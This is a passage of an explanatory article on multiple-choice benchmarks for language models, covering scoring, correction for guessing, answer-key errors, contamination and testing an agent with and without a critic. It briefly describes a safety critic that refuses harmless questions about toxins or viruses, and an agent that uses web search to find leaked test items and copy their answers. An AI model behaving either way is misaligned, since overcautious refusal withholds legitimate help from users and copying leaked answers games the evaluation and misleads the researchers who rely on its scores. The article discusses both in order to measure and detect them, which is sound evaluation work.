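# Multiple-choice benchmarks for language models and their use in comparing agent configurations

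## How multiple-choice questions are used to score language models and agents

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions for measuring what a language model can do. For each question, the model picks from a short list of answers, and a program counts how often its pick matches the one the benchmark's makers marked as correct. The best-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects. Developers quote scores on such benchmarks to compare a new model with its rivals. Researchers also use the questions to test a single addition to an AI agent, such as a second model call that criticises the first answer. They run the agent with and without the addition on the same questions and compare the two scores.

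*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army adopted the format for intelligence testing in 1917, and automatic marking later helped it spread to schools and college admissions. AI researchers began by borrowing questions from exams for people. The Allen Institute for AI ran a science-exam competition in 2016 and released ARC, a set of 7,787 school science questions, in 2018. MMLU followed in 2020, with questions ranging up to the level of professional exams in medicine and law. As models improved, researchers built harder sets. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes two of them, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, partly to make lucky guesses rarer. For GPQA, specialists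 wrote new questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### One item, from prompt to score

An item is one test question with its answer options and a record of which option counts as correct. This one paraphrases an item from ARC, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, introduced:

> Which of these can a person tell about a mineral by sight alone?
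>
> A. luster
> B. mass
> C. weight
> D. hardness

The key is the option that the benchmark counts as correct, here A. The other three options are distractors, wrong answers that should look plausible to someone who does not know the right one. "Hardness" is a good distractor because "mineral" and "hardness" occur together unusually often in web text. Clark and colleagues found that a simple program that scored options by word association got the item wrong.

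*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, describes a simple way to put such an item to a model. The prompt starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a named subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question with its options, and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), so the researchers compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's prediction. If a model gave A a probability of 0.48 and D a probability of 0.31, with less on the other two, its prediction would be A, which matches the key, and the item would score 1. The score doesn't depend on the margin, so a correct prediction scores 1 however confident the model is, and if D had been even slightly more probable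 than A, the item would have scored 0.

Agents usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a program has to find the chosen option in the output. In *ReasonLab*, a large comparison of prompting techniques, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) required the model to put its answer in a fixed machine-readable form, and their program read the last answer in that form. Accuracy is the share of items on which the extracted answer matches the answer key, so 125 matches on 200 items give an accuracy of 62.5%.

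### What guessing adds

Random guessing gets a four-option question right one time in four on average, so accuracy on a four-option test should be compared with a baseline of 25%. For ARC, Clark and colleagues put the baseline at 25.02%, because a few questions have three or five options. In early results on MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what random guessing would produce. Only the largest version, at 43.9%, scored clearly above the baseline.

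A simple model of guessing puts a number on the effect. Let a language model know the answers to a share p of the items and pick blindly among k options on all the others. It gets the known items right, and it gets one in k of the remaining items right by luck, so that

expected accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k.

With p at one half and four options, that comes to 0.5 + 0.125, or 62.5%. Solving the equation for p gives the chance-corrected score:

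chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

After correction for guessing, an accuracy of 62.5% on four-option questions becomes 0.375/0.75, or 50%. On ten-option questions it becomes 0.525/0.9, or 58.3%, because random guessing contributes much less. The largest GPT-3 model's 43.9% becomes about 25%.

School examiners used this correction long before anyone tested a language model. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the corrected score as the number of right answers minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of choices per item. A pupil who guesses blindly on all 40 items of a four-choice test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. If no items are left blank, dividing Frary's score by the number of items gives the chance-corrected score above.

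The know-or-guess assumption is crude because examinees often have partial knowledge. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee knows none of the answers to 15 four-choice items but can rule out one distractor on each. Guessing among the remaining three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, so the corrected score is 1⅔ points, while the know-or-guess model predicts zero. False beliefs have the opposite effect. A model that reliably picks hardness in the mineral item scores 0 on it, while a blind guesser averages 0.25, and enough such errors push the corrected score below zero. Frary also warns against treating the corrected score as the score on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, since people recognise answers that they could not have produced. The corrected score is best treated as a change of scale, with chance at 0 and a perfect paper at 1.

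When two agents answer every item of a benchmark whose items all have the same number of options, correcting for chance multiplies the gap between their accuracies by 4/3 for four options or 10/9 for ten, but doesn't change which agent is ahead. The correction is more useful for comparing results from benchmarks with different numbers of options, such as MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where equal accuracies are not equally far from chance.

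### Agents, components and the critic example

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model together with the code, prompts and tools that run it, and the scaffold is everything in the agent except the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions, what the agent keeps in view) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls), while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broader definition above includes both. Anthropic's guide also notes that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the surrounding code working together. A high score alone is therefore not enough to determine which of the two was responsible for it.

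Researchers study an agent's scaffold by separating it into components, which are parts that can each be removed. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) uses five: a planning instruction, access to tools, a working memory, a structured-reasoning format and a prompt for self-reflection. Each can be on or off, so one agent has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions. A configuration is one exact combination of model, settings and components. It includes settings because they can change the result even when the model and components stay the same. Preet and colleagues count the same model under two different reasoning settings as two configurations, so they have 27 configurations from 13 models.

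The simplest comparison has two configurations. Take an agent that answers science questions with a single call to a model, and call this the baseline, the configuration against which another is compared. The second configuration uses the same model and the same settings but adds a critic:

1. The model reads the item and drafts an answer with a short justification.
2. A second call, with instructions to look for mistakes, reads the item and the draft and writes objections.
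3. The model reads the objections and either keeps its draft or changes it.
4. The program extracts the final letter and compares it with the key.

On the mineral item the draft might be D. The critic objects that hardness takes a scratch test, the model switches to A, and the item turns from wrong to right. The reverse can happen just as well. The draft is A, the critic objects that dirt can hide a mineral's luster, and the model abandons a correct answer. The effect of the critic on accuracy is the first kind of switch minus the second. Here are some invented results on 200 four-option items, with the baseline's answers as the drafts:

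| | Right with critic | Wrong with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right without critic | 117 | 8 |
| Wrong without critic | 14 | 61 |

The baseline answers 125 items correctly (62.5%), and the agent with the critic answers 131 correctly (65.5%). This is a gain of three percentage points, or four after chance correction. The critic corrects 14 wrong answers but introduces 8 new mistakes. A critic that corrected 6 and introduced none would produce the same gain, but it would affect the agent differently.

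A critic's feedback can also lower a model's overall accuracy. *ReCrit* (2026), a study of how to train models to handle criticism, reports accuracy on the chemistry benchmark ChemBench before and after a critic step. A model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, fell from 56.0% to 54.5%, while one trained with the study's own method rose from 50.5% to 61.0%. The effect of feedback evidently depends on the model receiving it, and a model's accuracy before feedback is a poor guide to its accuracy afterward.

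The position of the critic is also part of an agent's configuration, so "we added a critic" can describe at least two different agents. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI agents meant to assist scientists, compares an agent with no critic, the same agent with a critic right after it drafts its plan, and the same agent with a critic at the end of its analysis. Its questions are open-ended, so the scoring differs from that of a multiple-choice test, but the same comparison can be made with multiple-choice questions.

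### Two questions for a pair of configurations

Researchers ask two questions about such a pair. One is whether the component raises accuracy. A critic, for example, requires extra model calls, which are meant to produce better answers. More components don't necessarily make a better agent. In every setting that Liu tested, some smaller selection of the five components did at least as well as all five together.

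The other question is whether a component added for safety lowers accuracy. Suppose the critic is instructed to look for dangerous content in the draft and make the agent withhold it. Developers would not expect this critic to improve accuracy, but they may worry that it will also block harmless questions about toxins or viruses. A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer because it contains no letter that matches the key, so an overcautious critic lowers the agent's score. Preet and colleagues, for example, mark an item wrong when three attempts produce no readable answer.

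A test can show that a component helps only if the baseline gets enough items wrong for the component to fix. Showing that a safety component does no harm requires a test large enough to detect a small loss, because a short test on which the two scores match may have missed it. Anthropic similarly advises developers that "capability" tests should start with a low pass rate, while "regression" tests, which check that an agent still handles what it used to handle, should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a warning.

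### Why researchers choose this test, and what it leaves out

The main advantage of multiple-choice questions is that they can be scored automatically, by comparing a letter with a key, without a judge. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test that was simple to evaluate, and they considered free text notoriously hard to grade, with no standard metric. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility as the advantages of grading by code. These advantages are considerable when there are many answers to grade. Preet and colleagues scored 480,927 answers to roughly 4,300 questions, which would have taken a human marker about 8,000 hours at one minute per answer.

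Fixed items also make the comparison fairer, because both configurations answer the same 200 questions and neither can lead because its questions were easier. The researcher can also see exactly which answers the critic changed. Many earlier results are available for comparison. Balepur and colleagues found that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice, as were 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. However, Preet and colleagues point out that published gains from prompting techniques come from different models, prompt wordings and answer-extraction rules, so they can't be attributed to the technique alone. Researchers therefore still need to run their own baseline.

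The format gains these advantages by not requiring the agent to compose an answer that a reader could use or to keep a long task on course. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of the queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations involve judging or comparing given answers, the skill needed to pick an option. Each item also ends with one answer, whereas Anthropic notes that an early mistake can spread and compound in work that takes many steps.

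Multiple-choice tests don't measure an agent's actions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a conversation, when the real test is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A multiple-choice test can check only what the agent says. A critic may be excellent at stopping an agent from paying the wrong invoice, but a question about the luster of minerals doesn't test that ability, so the critic's accuracy score would be the same without it.

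## Choosing a benchmark and checking its questions

A poor choice of questions can determine the result when a researcher tests whether a critic helps an agent. If the agent already answers nearly every question correctly, the critic has almost nothing to fix. If many of the answer keys are wrong, the critic can lower the agent's score by correcting its answers.

### The benchmarks in common use

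The table below lists common general benchmarks, and its last column gives either a mean or a best score. A "mean" is the average accuracy of ten models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and Command R families. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, ran these models on up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks, and the means for ARC, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and SuperGPQA are calculated from the accuracies they report for flawed and unflawed items. A "best" is the top score of a single configuration. The best scores for MedQA and SuperGPQA come from Preet and colleagues. They name four datasets on which no configuration reached 70%, and MedQA is not among them, which suggests that its best score was at least 70%. The score for GPQA's Diamond subset is the one OpenAI reported for its own model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

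| Benchmark | Items | Options | Subject | Origin of the items | Accuracy reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 7,787 | mostly 4 | school science | exams for pupils | 88% (mean) |
| HellaSwag | about 70,000 | 4 | everyday situations | real texts, with wrong endings from a language model | 78% (mean) |
| CommonsenseQA | about 12,000 | 5 | common sense | crowdworkers | 78% (mean) |
| OpenBookQA | about 6,000 | 4 | elementary science | crowdworkers | 87% (mean) |
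| MedQA | about 12,700 in English | 4 or 5 | medicine | medical licensing exams | at least 70% (best) |
| MMLU | 15,908 | 4 | 57 school, college and professional subjects | exams and practice questions from the web | 79% (mean) |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 | 14 broad subject areas | MMLU and three other sources, with distractors from GPT-4-Turbo | 63% (mean) |
| GPQA (Diamond subset) | 448 (198) | 4 | biology, physics, chemistry | specialists | 96% (best, on Diamond) |
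| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 9.67 on average | 285 graduate subfields | specialists and students, with help from language models | 48% (mean), 63.8% (best) |

The means understate what a strong model can do. Across all twelve benchmarks GPT-5 averaged 87.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Lite averaged 53.0%.

Most comparisons use only part of a benchmark. MMLU has a test set of 14,079 questions and a validation set of 1,540, on which researchers can adjust their settings. ARC has an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. Clark and colleagues put a question in the Challenge Set only if two simple programs had both answered it wrongly. One program searched a body of text, and the other scored word associations. The neural models of 2018 couldn't clearly beat random guessing on the Challenge Set. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists 1,172 questions in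 the set's test portion.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a well-known harder test, is missing from the table because it is only partly multiple-choice. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, but only 24% of them, about 600, offer options, always five or more. The rest require a short exact answer, which a language model checks against a reference answer. The overall score therefore mixes two formats, and the correction for guessing makes sense only for the multiple-choice questions.

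### How people and models wrote the questions

Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate and undergraduate students collect the MMLU questions by hand from free websites, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. This gave them at least 100 test questions in every subject, but it also meant that much of the benchmark was on the web before the benchmark existed. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate that combines the scores of exam-takers at the 95th percentile, where those were available, with educated guesses for the other subjects. No group of people has taken the whole test and scored 89.8%, so a model that scores higher has not beaten a measured expert score.

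By early 2024 the leading models had bunched together at 86% to 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, made a harder successor in four steps:

1. They ran eight small open models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly.
2. They added problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two research collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. Where a problem had no options, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote three distractors.
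3. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote six more distractors for each question, which brought the options from four to ten.
4. Experts checked the answers and discarded unsuitable questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the distractors for any that might be correct, and the experts reviewed what it flagged.

In the questions taken from MMLU alone, the review found 350 wrong answers and 1,953 distractors that were actually correct. The experts deleted such distractors, so 17% of the finished questions have fewer than ten options. MMLU-Pro separated models much better than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about one point on MMLU and by nine points on MMLU-Pro.

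Wang and colleagues also sorted 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers by cause, which can help researchers choose a component to test. They attributed 39% of the errors to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. A critic might catch a bad inference, and a calculator would prevent slips in arithmetic. A model that never learned the relevant fact probably needs a search tool, so a critic will probably help little on questions of pure recall.

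GPQA's makers asked specialists for questions that a web search wouldn't answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes how they validated it. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after allowing for errors discovered later. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, nine points above chance, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of more than half an hour per question.

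The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered wrongly. This rule makes the answer keys more trustworthy because it discards questions on which an expert disagreed with the author. However, the experts' 65% score on the full set can't be used to estimate human performance on Diamond, because Diamond's questions were selected using the same experts' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out.

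*SuperGPQA* (2025), from a team that included ByteDance researchers, applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. Specialists chose the sources, and students at leading Chinese universities turned the material into multiple-choice questions. Language models and specialists then screened the results. An early version of the process wasted much of the money because the team let students choose the sources, and specialists judged most of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable. The team had also trusted answers from exercise websites, and many of those answers were wrong. At release, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.8%.

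### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the baseline's accuracy and the highest accuracy the benchmark allows. It is the first thing to check, because a component can't raise accuracy by more than the headroom, and in practice it will raise it by much less.

A little algebra shows how strongly headroom affects a comparison. Let the baseline's accuracy be b. Suppose that the critic repairs a share f of the baseline's wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Then

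change in accuracy = f(1 − b) − s·b.

In the invented example of the previous section, the critic repaired 14 of 75 wrong answers and spoiled 8 of 125 right ones, so f is about 0.187 and s is 0.064. If the same critic were used on a benchmark where the baseline scores 96%, its repairs would add only 0.7 points, because there are few wrong answers left, and the spoiled answers would subtract 6.1. The score would fall by more than five points, compared with a gain of three in the earlier example. At these rates, the critic breaks even when the baseline scores about 74%.

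The rates wouldn't stay exactly the same, because a model tends to be more confident in its answers on an easy test, so a critic would probably lead it to change fewer of them. But the effect has the same direction for any component that sometimes makes answers worse. A researcher who tests such a component only where scores are near the ceiling may conclude that it is useless when it would have helped on harder questions.

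Very low baselines also cause trouble. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first eight models that Phan and colleagues list scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, which in theory leaves a lot of room for improvement. But many of the missed questions are beyond any critic's help, because the model can't solve them and neither can its critic, which is usually the same model. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

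Keeping only the questions that the baseline gets wrong creates headroom but biases the comparison, because some of those wrong answers can be due to chance. Phan and colleagues accepted a question only after several leading models had failed it, and for multiple-choice questions those models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Leading models still got some of the accepted questions right afterwards, which Phan and colleagues attribute to random variation in the models' answers. If a researcher filters the questions by the baseline's own failures and then adds a critic, the baseline's recorded score is 0% by construction, so the second run will look like an improvement even if the critic does nothing. The researcher would need to run the baseline again on the filtered questions before comparing the two configurations.

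### Are multiple-choice benchmarks saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to its ceiling for anyone to tell them apart. Two publications from mid-2026 appear to disagree about whether multiple-choice tests are saturated.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, declared the usual kind of reasoning benchmark obsolete in its May 2026 newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* These benchmarks use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can finish within hours. The main example was GPQA, which the newsletter said had lasted remarkably well but was by then "clearly saturated". Epoch AI proposes dropping at least one of these three constraints, for example by adding images, lengthening the task or accepting answers that are hard to grade.

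In July, Preet and colleagues concluded from their ReasonLab results that reports of saturation looked premature. Average accuracy across all configurations was below 70% on six of their ten datasets. The averages ranged from 39.5% on SuperGPQA to 83.4% on OpenBookQA. On four datasets, even the best configuration scored below 70%, with 65.0% on Time-MQA (questions about time series), 64.8% on CorrectBench, 63.8% on SuperGPQA and 59.0% on FailureSensorIQ (questions about industrial sensors).

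Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides considered different datasets and models. GPQA is not one of the ten datasets in ReasonLab, so the July results can't contradict Epoch AI about it. The 96% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra two months later is consistent with Epoch AI's verdict. The choice of models matters as much as the choice of datasets. The finding about six datasets out of ten rests on averages over every configuration, including an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 35.0% across the whole suite. Such an average can stay low long after the strongest models have mastered a test. Saturation depends on the best scores. GPT-6 Astra did not yet exist, and the best configuration to complete all ten datasets, GPT-5.4 with a medium reasoning budget, scored 73.9%.

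The four datasets that held every configuration below 70% are better evidence for Preet and colleagues. SuperGPQA is the most interesting of them because its best score in ReasonLab, on a sample of 500 questions, is only two points above DeepSeek-R1's score on the full set in early 2025. One explanation is that the questions are hard and ReasonLab didn't include the strongest models of 2026. Another is that models can't reliably answer part of the remaining third because those questions are defective. *BenchMarker* gives some support to the second explanation. It found that 77% of the sampled SuperGPQA items broke at least two rules of good question-writing, and that the ten models averaged 45% on those items and 57% on the others.

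Preet and colleagues argue that their estimate of headroom is, if anything, too low, because models may have seen some of the questions in training and scored higher as a result. Leaked questions do have that effect, but wrong answer keys and unclear questions lower scores and make the headroom look larger than it is. An accuracy of 63.8% alone doesn't show how much of the gap to 100% comes from difficult questions and how much from faulty ones.

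In a comparison of two versions of an agent, the baseline's own score matters more than whether the benchmark is saturated in general. On ReasonLab's 4,348 shared questions, GPT-5.4 scored 61.2% with reasoning switched off and 73.9% with it on, so this one setting removed nearly 13 points of room for improvement. A published score for the same model is therefore a weak guide to the baseline's score, and a pilot run of the actual baseline on about a hundred questions is a better one.

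### Wrong keys

A model that answers every question correctly scores 100% only if the answer key has no errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such errors in MMLU, the most widely used benchmark. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of its 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and consulted the original source wherever they could find it. The checked questions make up MMLU-Redux.

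The experts checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether MMLU had marked that option as the answer. They found questions that failed each check. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and a faulty conversion turned the last part of the question into option A and dropped the real option D. In formal logic, the key to one question marks a formula as correct and an equivalent one, which differs only in its brackets, as wrong. Questions on professional law assume American law without mentioning it.

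More than 9% of the checked questions had an error. The estimate for the whole of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, because its subjects differ in size. Some subjects had far more errors than others. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and the answer key was clearly wrong for a third of all questions. In both logical fallacies and college chemistry, more than 20% of the questions were faulty.

These numbers limit how high a meaningful score can be. An examinee who knew all the material but lost every faulty question would score about 93.5% on MMLU. The real limit is somewhat higher, because the examinee could still match the key on questions with two correct options or unclear wording. Phan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the best models had already passed 90%, which leaves little room for a component to improve the score. A model that scores well above the limit is presumably reproducing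 MMLU's mistakes.

Gema and colleagues found that most models did worse on the faulty questions than on the sound ones, but in professional law and formal logic some did equally well or better on the faulty ones. Correct reasoning should lead to a different answer from a wrong key, so a model that matches the key may have seen the question with its wrong answer during training. The SuperGPQA team noticed the same thing when GPT-4o and other models repeated both the wrong answers and the wrong derivations from several exercise websites. The team began to treat a question as suspect if several strong models chose the same wrong option.

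The faulty answer keys clearly distorted the ten models' virology scores, which were all between 55% and 60% before the audit and between 86% and 93% once Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions. The corrected ranking is not much more reliable than the original, because only 43 questions remained and the best and worst scores differ by just three questions. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but the 16th place comes from a public leaderboard with more than 50 models, while the first place is among the ten. Among those ten alone, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first.

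GPQA Diamond has fewer errors, as its selection rule suggests. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a project that collects flawed solutions for research on supervising AI, had 20 specialists review all 198 questions. They disagreed with the answer key on seven, and for several of those, one of GPQA's own validators had already expressed doubt. If all seven keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. OpenAI's 96% for GPT-6 Astra corresponds to about 190. Only an item-by-item check would show whether the model missed the doubtful questions or others, but either way Diamond has almost no room left to measure an improvement to it.

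Wrong answer keys can be especially harmful in a test of a critic. If the baseline's draft matches a wrong key and the critic leads the model to switch to the true answer, the program records the correction as a mistake. At MMLU's error rate, about 13 of 200 questions would be faulty, and the critic in the invented example came out ahead by only six questions. To check whether faulty questions affected the result, the researcher only needs to read the 22 questions on which the critic changed the outcome, ideally without knowing which configuration gave which answer.

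### Leaked questions and how to find them

Contamination means that benchmark questions or their answers are in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score is a weaker measure of what it can work out. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. One sign is that a model gives the same answer as the answer key even where the key is wrong. Another is a drop in accuracy on questions that have never been public, and Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to check for this.

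To look for leaked questions, the *BenchMarker* toolkit sends each question and its keyed answer to a search engine, and a language model judges whether any result contains the item exactly or almost exactly. A page that only explains the relevant fact doesn't count. To test the method, Balepur and colleagues had people search for 229 questions by hand. The best combination, Google with GPT-5 as the judge, agreed with them 71% of the time. It was right about 86% of the items it flagged, and most of its mistakes were leaked items it failed to find, so the toolkit's figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

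It found 45% of the sampled MMLU questions online, 39% of those from ARC, and 47% of those from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It found only 6% each for CommonsenseQA and SuperGPQA, and none for HellaSwag. Questions from real exams leak more because people post them as study aids, for example on flashcard and tutoring sites. Age doesn't explain the pattern, since HellaSwag is older than TruthfulQA.

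An item's presence on the web doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it, and the difference in accuracy between leaked and unleaked questions varies by benchmark. The ten models averaged 85% on the leaked MMLU questions and 75% on the rest. On ARC the difference was only three points, and on CommonsenseQA the models did slightly worse on the leaked questions. Leaked and unleaked questions may also differ in difficulty, since questions don't leak at random. The ten-point gap on MMLU is consistent with memorisation but doesn't measure it, so subtracting the gap from a model's score would be a mistake.

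### Badly written questions

The same toolkit checks for answers that a model can guess from the options alone, and for bad writing. The writing check uses 19 rules that educators apply to exam questions, such as stating the problem clearly, keeping the options grammatically consistent with the question and making every distractor plausible. Education researchers consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. In seven of the twelve benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, more than 90% of the items failed this standard. Every sampled HellaSwag item failed. The failure rates were lower for ARC (43%) and MMLU (64%), whose questions educators had written for real students.

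Some of these violations matter more than others. A rule against "none of the above", for example, protects students from confusion, but language models may not need that protection. Still, the ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more violations and 83% on the rest, and their average was lower on the items with two or more violations in all eleven benchmarks that had both kinds.

Balepur and colleagues then removed flawed items and ranked the ten models again. Removing leaked items left the order unchanged. Removing badly written items moved models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less. The study used the judges that agreed best with its human annotators, and for writing flaws in these benchmarks the best was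 Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 81.5% agreement. Its rise to first place calls for caution because it probably helped to decide which questions to remove, and it may have kept those it could easily interpret. Its lead over GPT-5 on the remaining items was 0.3 points.

Attempts to repair a benchmark can also introduce new faults. The toolkit's estimates for MMLU-Pro suggest that the extra distractors lowered accuracy partly because some of them are also correct. Compared with MMLU, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%. These figures are based on a language model's judgements, not an expert audit. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", and GPT-4-Turbo added the distractor "does not change". Both answers are clearly right,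 but an agent that picks the second is marked wrong. The expert review that Wang and colleagues carried out evidently didn't catch every fault.

### When contamination cancels out

Contamination can decide a comparison between two models, because one may have memorised more of the test than the other. It is less likely to decide a comparison between two configurations of one model, such as the agent with and without the critic, because both have the same training data and neither starts with more memorised answers.

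Contamination can still shrink the measured difference between two configurations. Suppose both answer a memorised share m of the items correctly whatever the component does, and the component adds a gain g on the remaining items. The measured gain is then (1 − m)g, so contamination of this kind hides part of a real effect but doesn't create a false one. If a model had memorised 45% of a test, a component that adds four points on fresh questions would appear to add 2.2.

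The protection fails when the component changes the agent's access to leaked answers, and a search tool is the clearest case. Balepur and colleagues found 24% of the sampled MMLU-Pro questions online, and they point out that a model with web access can cheat by finding the question and repeating its answer. If a baseline agent scores 60% on both the leaked and unleaked questions in such a test, a search tool that finds the leaked questions and copies their answers adds 40% of 24%, or 9.6 points, without improving the agent's ability to research a question. GPQA's design does not prevent this, because the non-experts who validated it searched for the underlying science before the questions and answers had been published.

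Other components can break the symmetry less visibly. A critic that is a different model from the one drafting the answers may have been trained on the test. An agent with a memory can carry answers from one run to the next if the memory stores feedback about which answers were right. The bias can also go against the component. A model may produce a memorised answer only when the question has its original wording, so a component that rephrases questions could lower the score and look harmful, although it would do no damage on fresh questions.

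For a search tool, the most direct check is to log every page the agent opens and search it for the text of the test question. The researcher can also block sites where the items appear, or report the gain separately for questions that a web search doesn't find. None of these measures is complete, because the automatic search misses many leaked items. But if the tool's advantage is large on leaked questions and disappears on the others, it probably comes from finding the test items online.

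### Choosing for a small model, a frontier model and a medical agent

For a small open model, the main risk is a test that is too hard. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct scored 41.0%, which shows that the model knows some of the material but leaves a critic many mistakes to work on. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 15.9%, not far above the roughly 11% expected from guessing. ARC's Challenge Set, or the questions in MMLU-Redux that passed the audit, would suit such a weak model better. SuperGPQA can also work if the researcher selects questions by difficulty. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, scored 44.8% on its easy questions and 20.0% on its hard ones. MMLU-Pro is a poor choice for any of the eight models used to filter its questions, which include Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and the small Llama 2 models. The filter removed many questions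 that these models could answer, so their scores are artificially low compared with those of other small models.

For a frontier model, the right benchmark depends on what the component is for. MMLU and GPQA Diamond are useless for showing that a critic improves GPT-6 Astra or a similar model, because the model's remaining errors are about as numerous as the questions with doubtful answer keys. SuperGPQA is the natural candidate among the benchmarks in the table, provided that the researcher first reads a sample of the baseline's wrong answers to see how many are due to faults in the questions. The 600 or so multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam are another possibility, but they need a new baseline, since Phan and colleagues thought it plausible in early 2025 that models would score above 50% on the exam by the end of that year. If the baseline is near the ceiling on these questions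 too, the researcher should follow Epoch AI's advice and move to other kinds of tasks.

If the critic is there for safety, a saturated benchmark is an advantage, as it is for any regression test. When a model answers 190 of Diamond's 198 questions correctly, an overcautious critic could visibly lower the score on any of those 190, some of which are about biology and chemistry.

A score on general questions is a poor substitute for a score on medical ones when evaluating a medical agent. MedQA is the usual starting point. ReasonLab also includes CURE-Bench, which has questions on choosing drug treatments. SuperGPQA has 2,755 medical questions, but only about 3% require a calculation, so a calculator would make almost no difference to the overall score on them, while a tool that looks up drug interactions might make more. MMLU's medical subjects need more care because more than half of the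 checked virology questions were faulty, and the professional medicine questions include practice material for the US licensing exam that was free on the web from the start. An agent that searches the web could find that material and copy the answers, so researchers testing its search tool should first check whether the tool can find the questions.

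## Turning an agent's output into a score

A benchmark's answer key is a list of letters, but a language model produces probabilities and an agent produces text. The researcher needs a rule that turns either output into a chosen option. The rule can compare the probabilities of the option letters, compare the probabilities of the full option texts, or extract the answer from the agent's text. The choice of rule can change a score by more than most of the agent's components do.

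### One item under three scoring rules

The item below paraphrases one that Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, use to show how scoring methods disagree:

> A desert is usually
>
> A. dry and covered with grass
> B. green and tropical
> C. arid and parched
> D. dry, damp and lush

The key is C. Suppose that a model produces these invented numbers:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the option | Log probability of the full text | Log probability per token |
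|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 5 | −11.5 | −2.3 |
| B | 0.06 | 3 | −9.9 | −3.3 |
| C (key) | 0.37 | 3 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| D | 0.16 | 5 | −10.5 | −2.1 |

Under the letter comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues used for MMLU, the model's choice is A, so the item scores 0.

To compare full texts, the researcher shows the model only the question and calculates how probable each option is as a continuation. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

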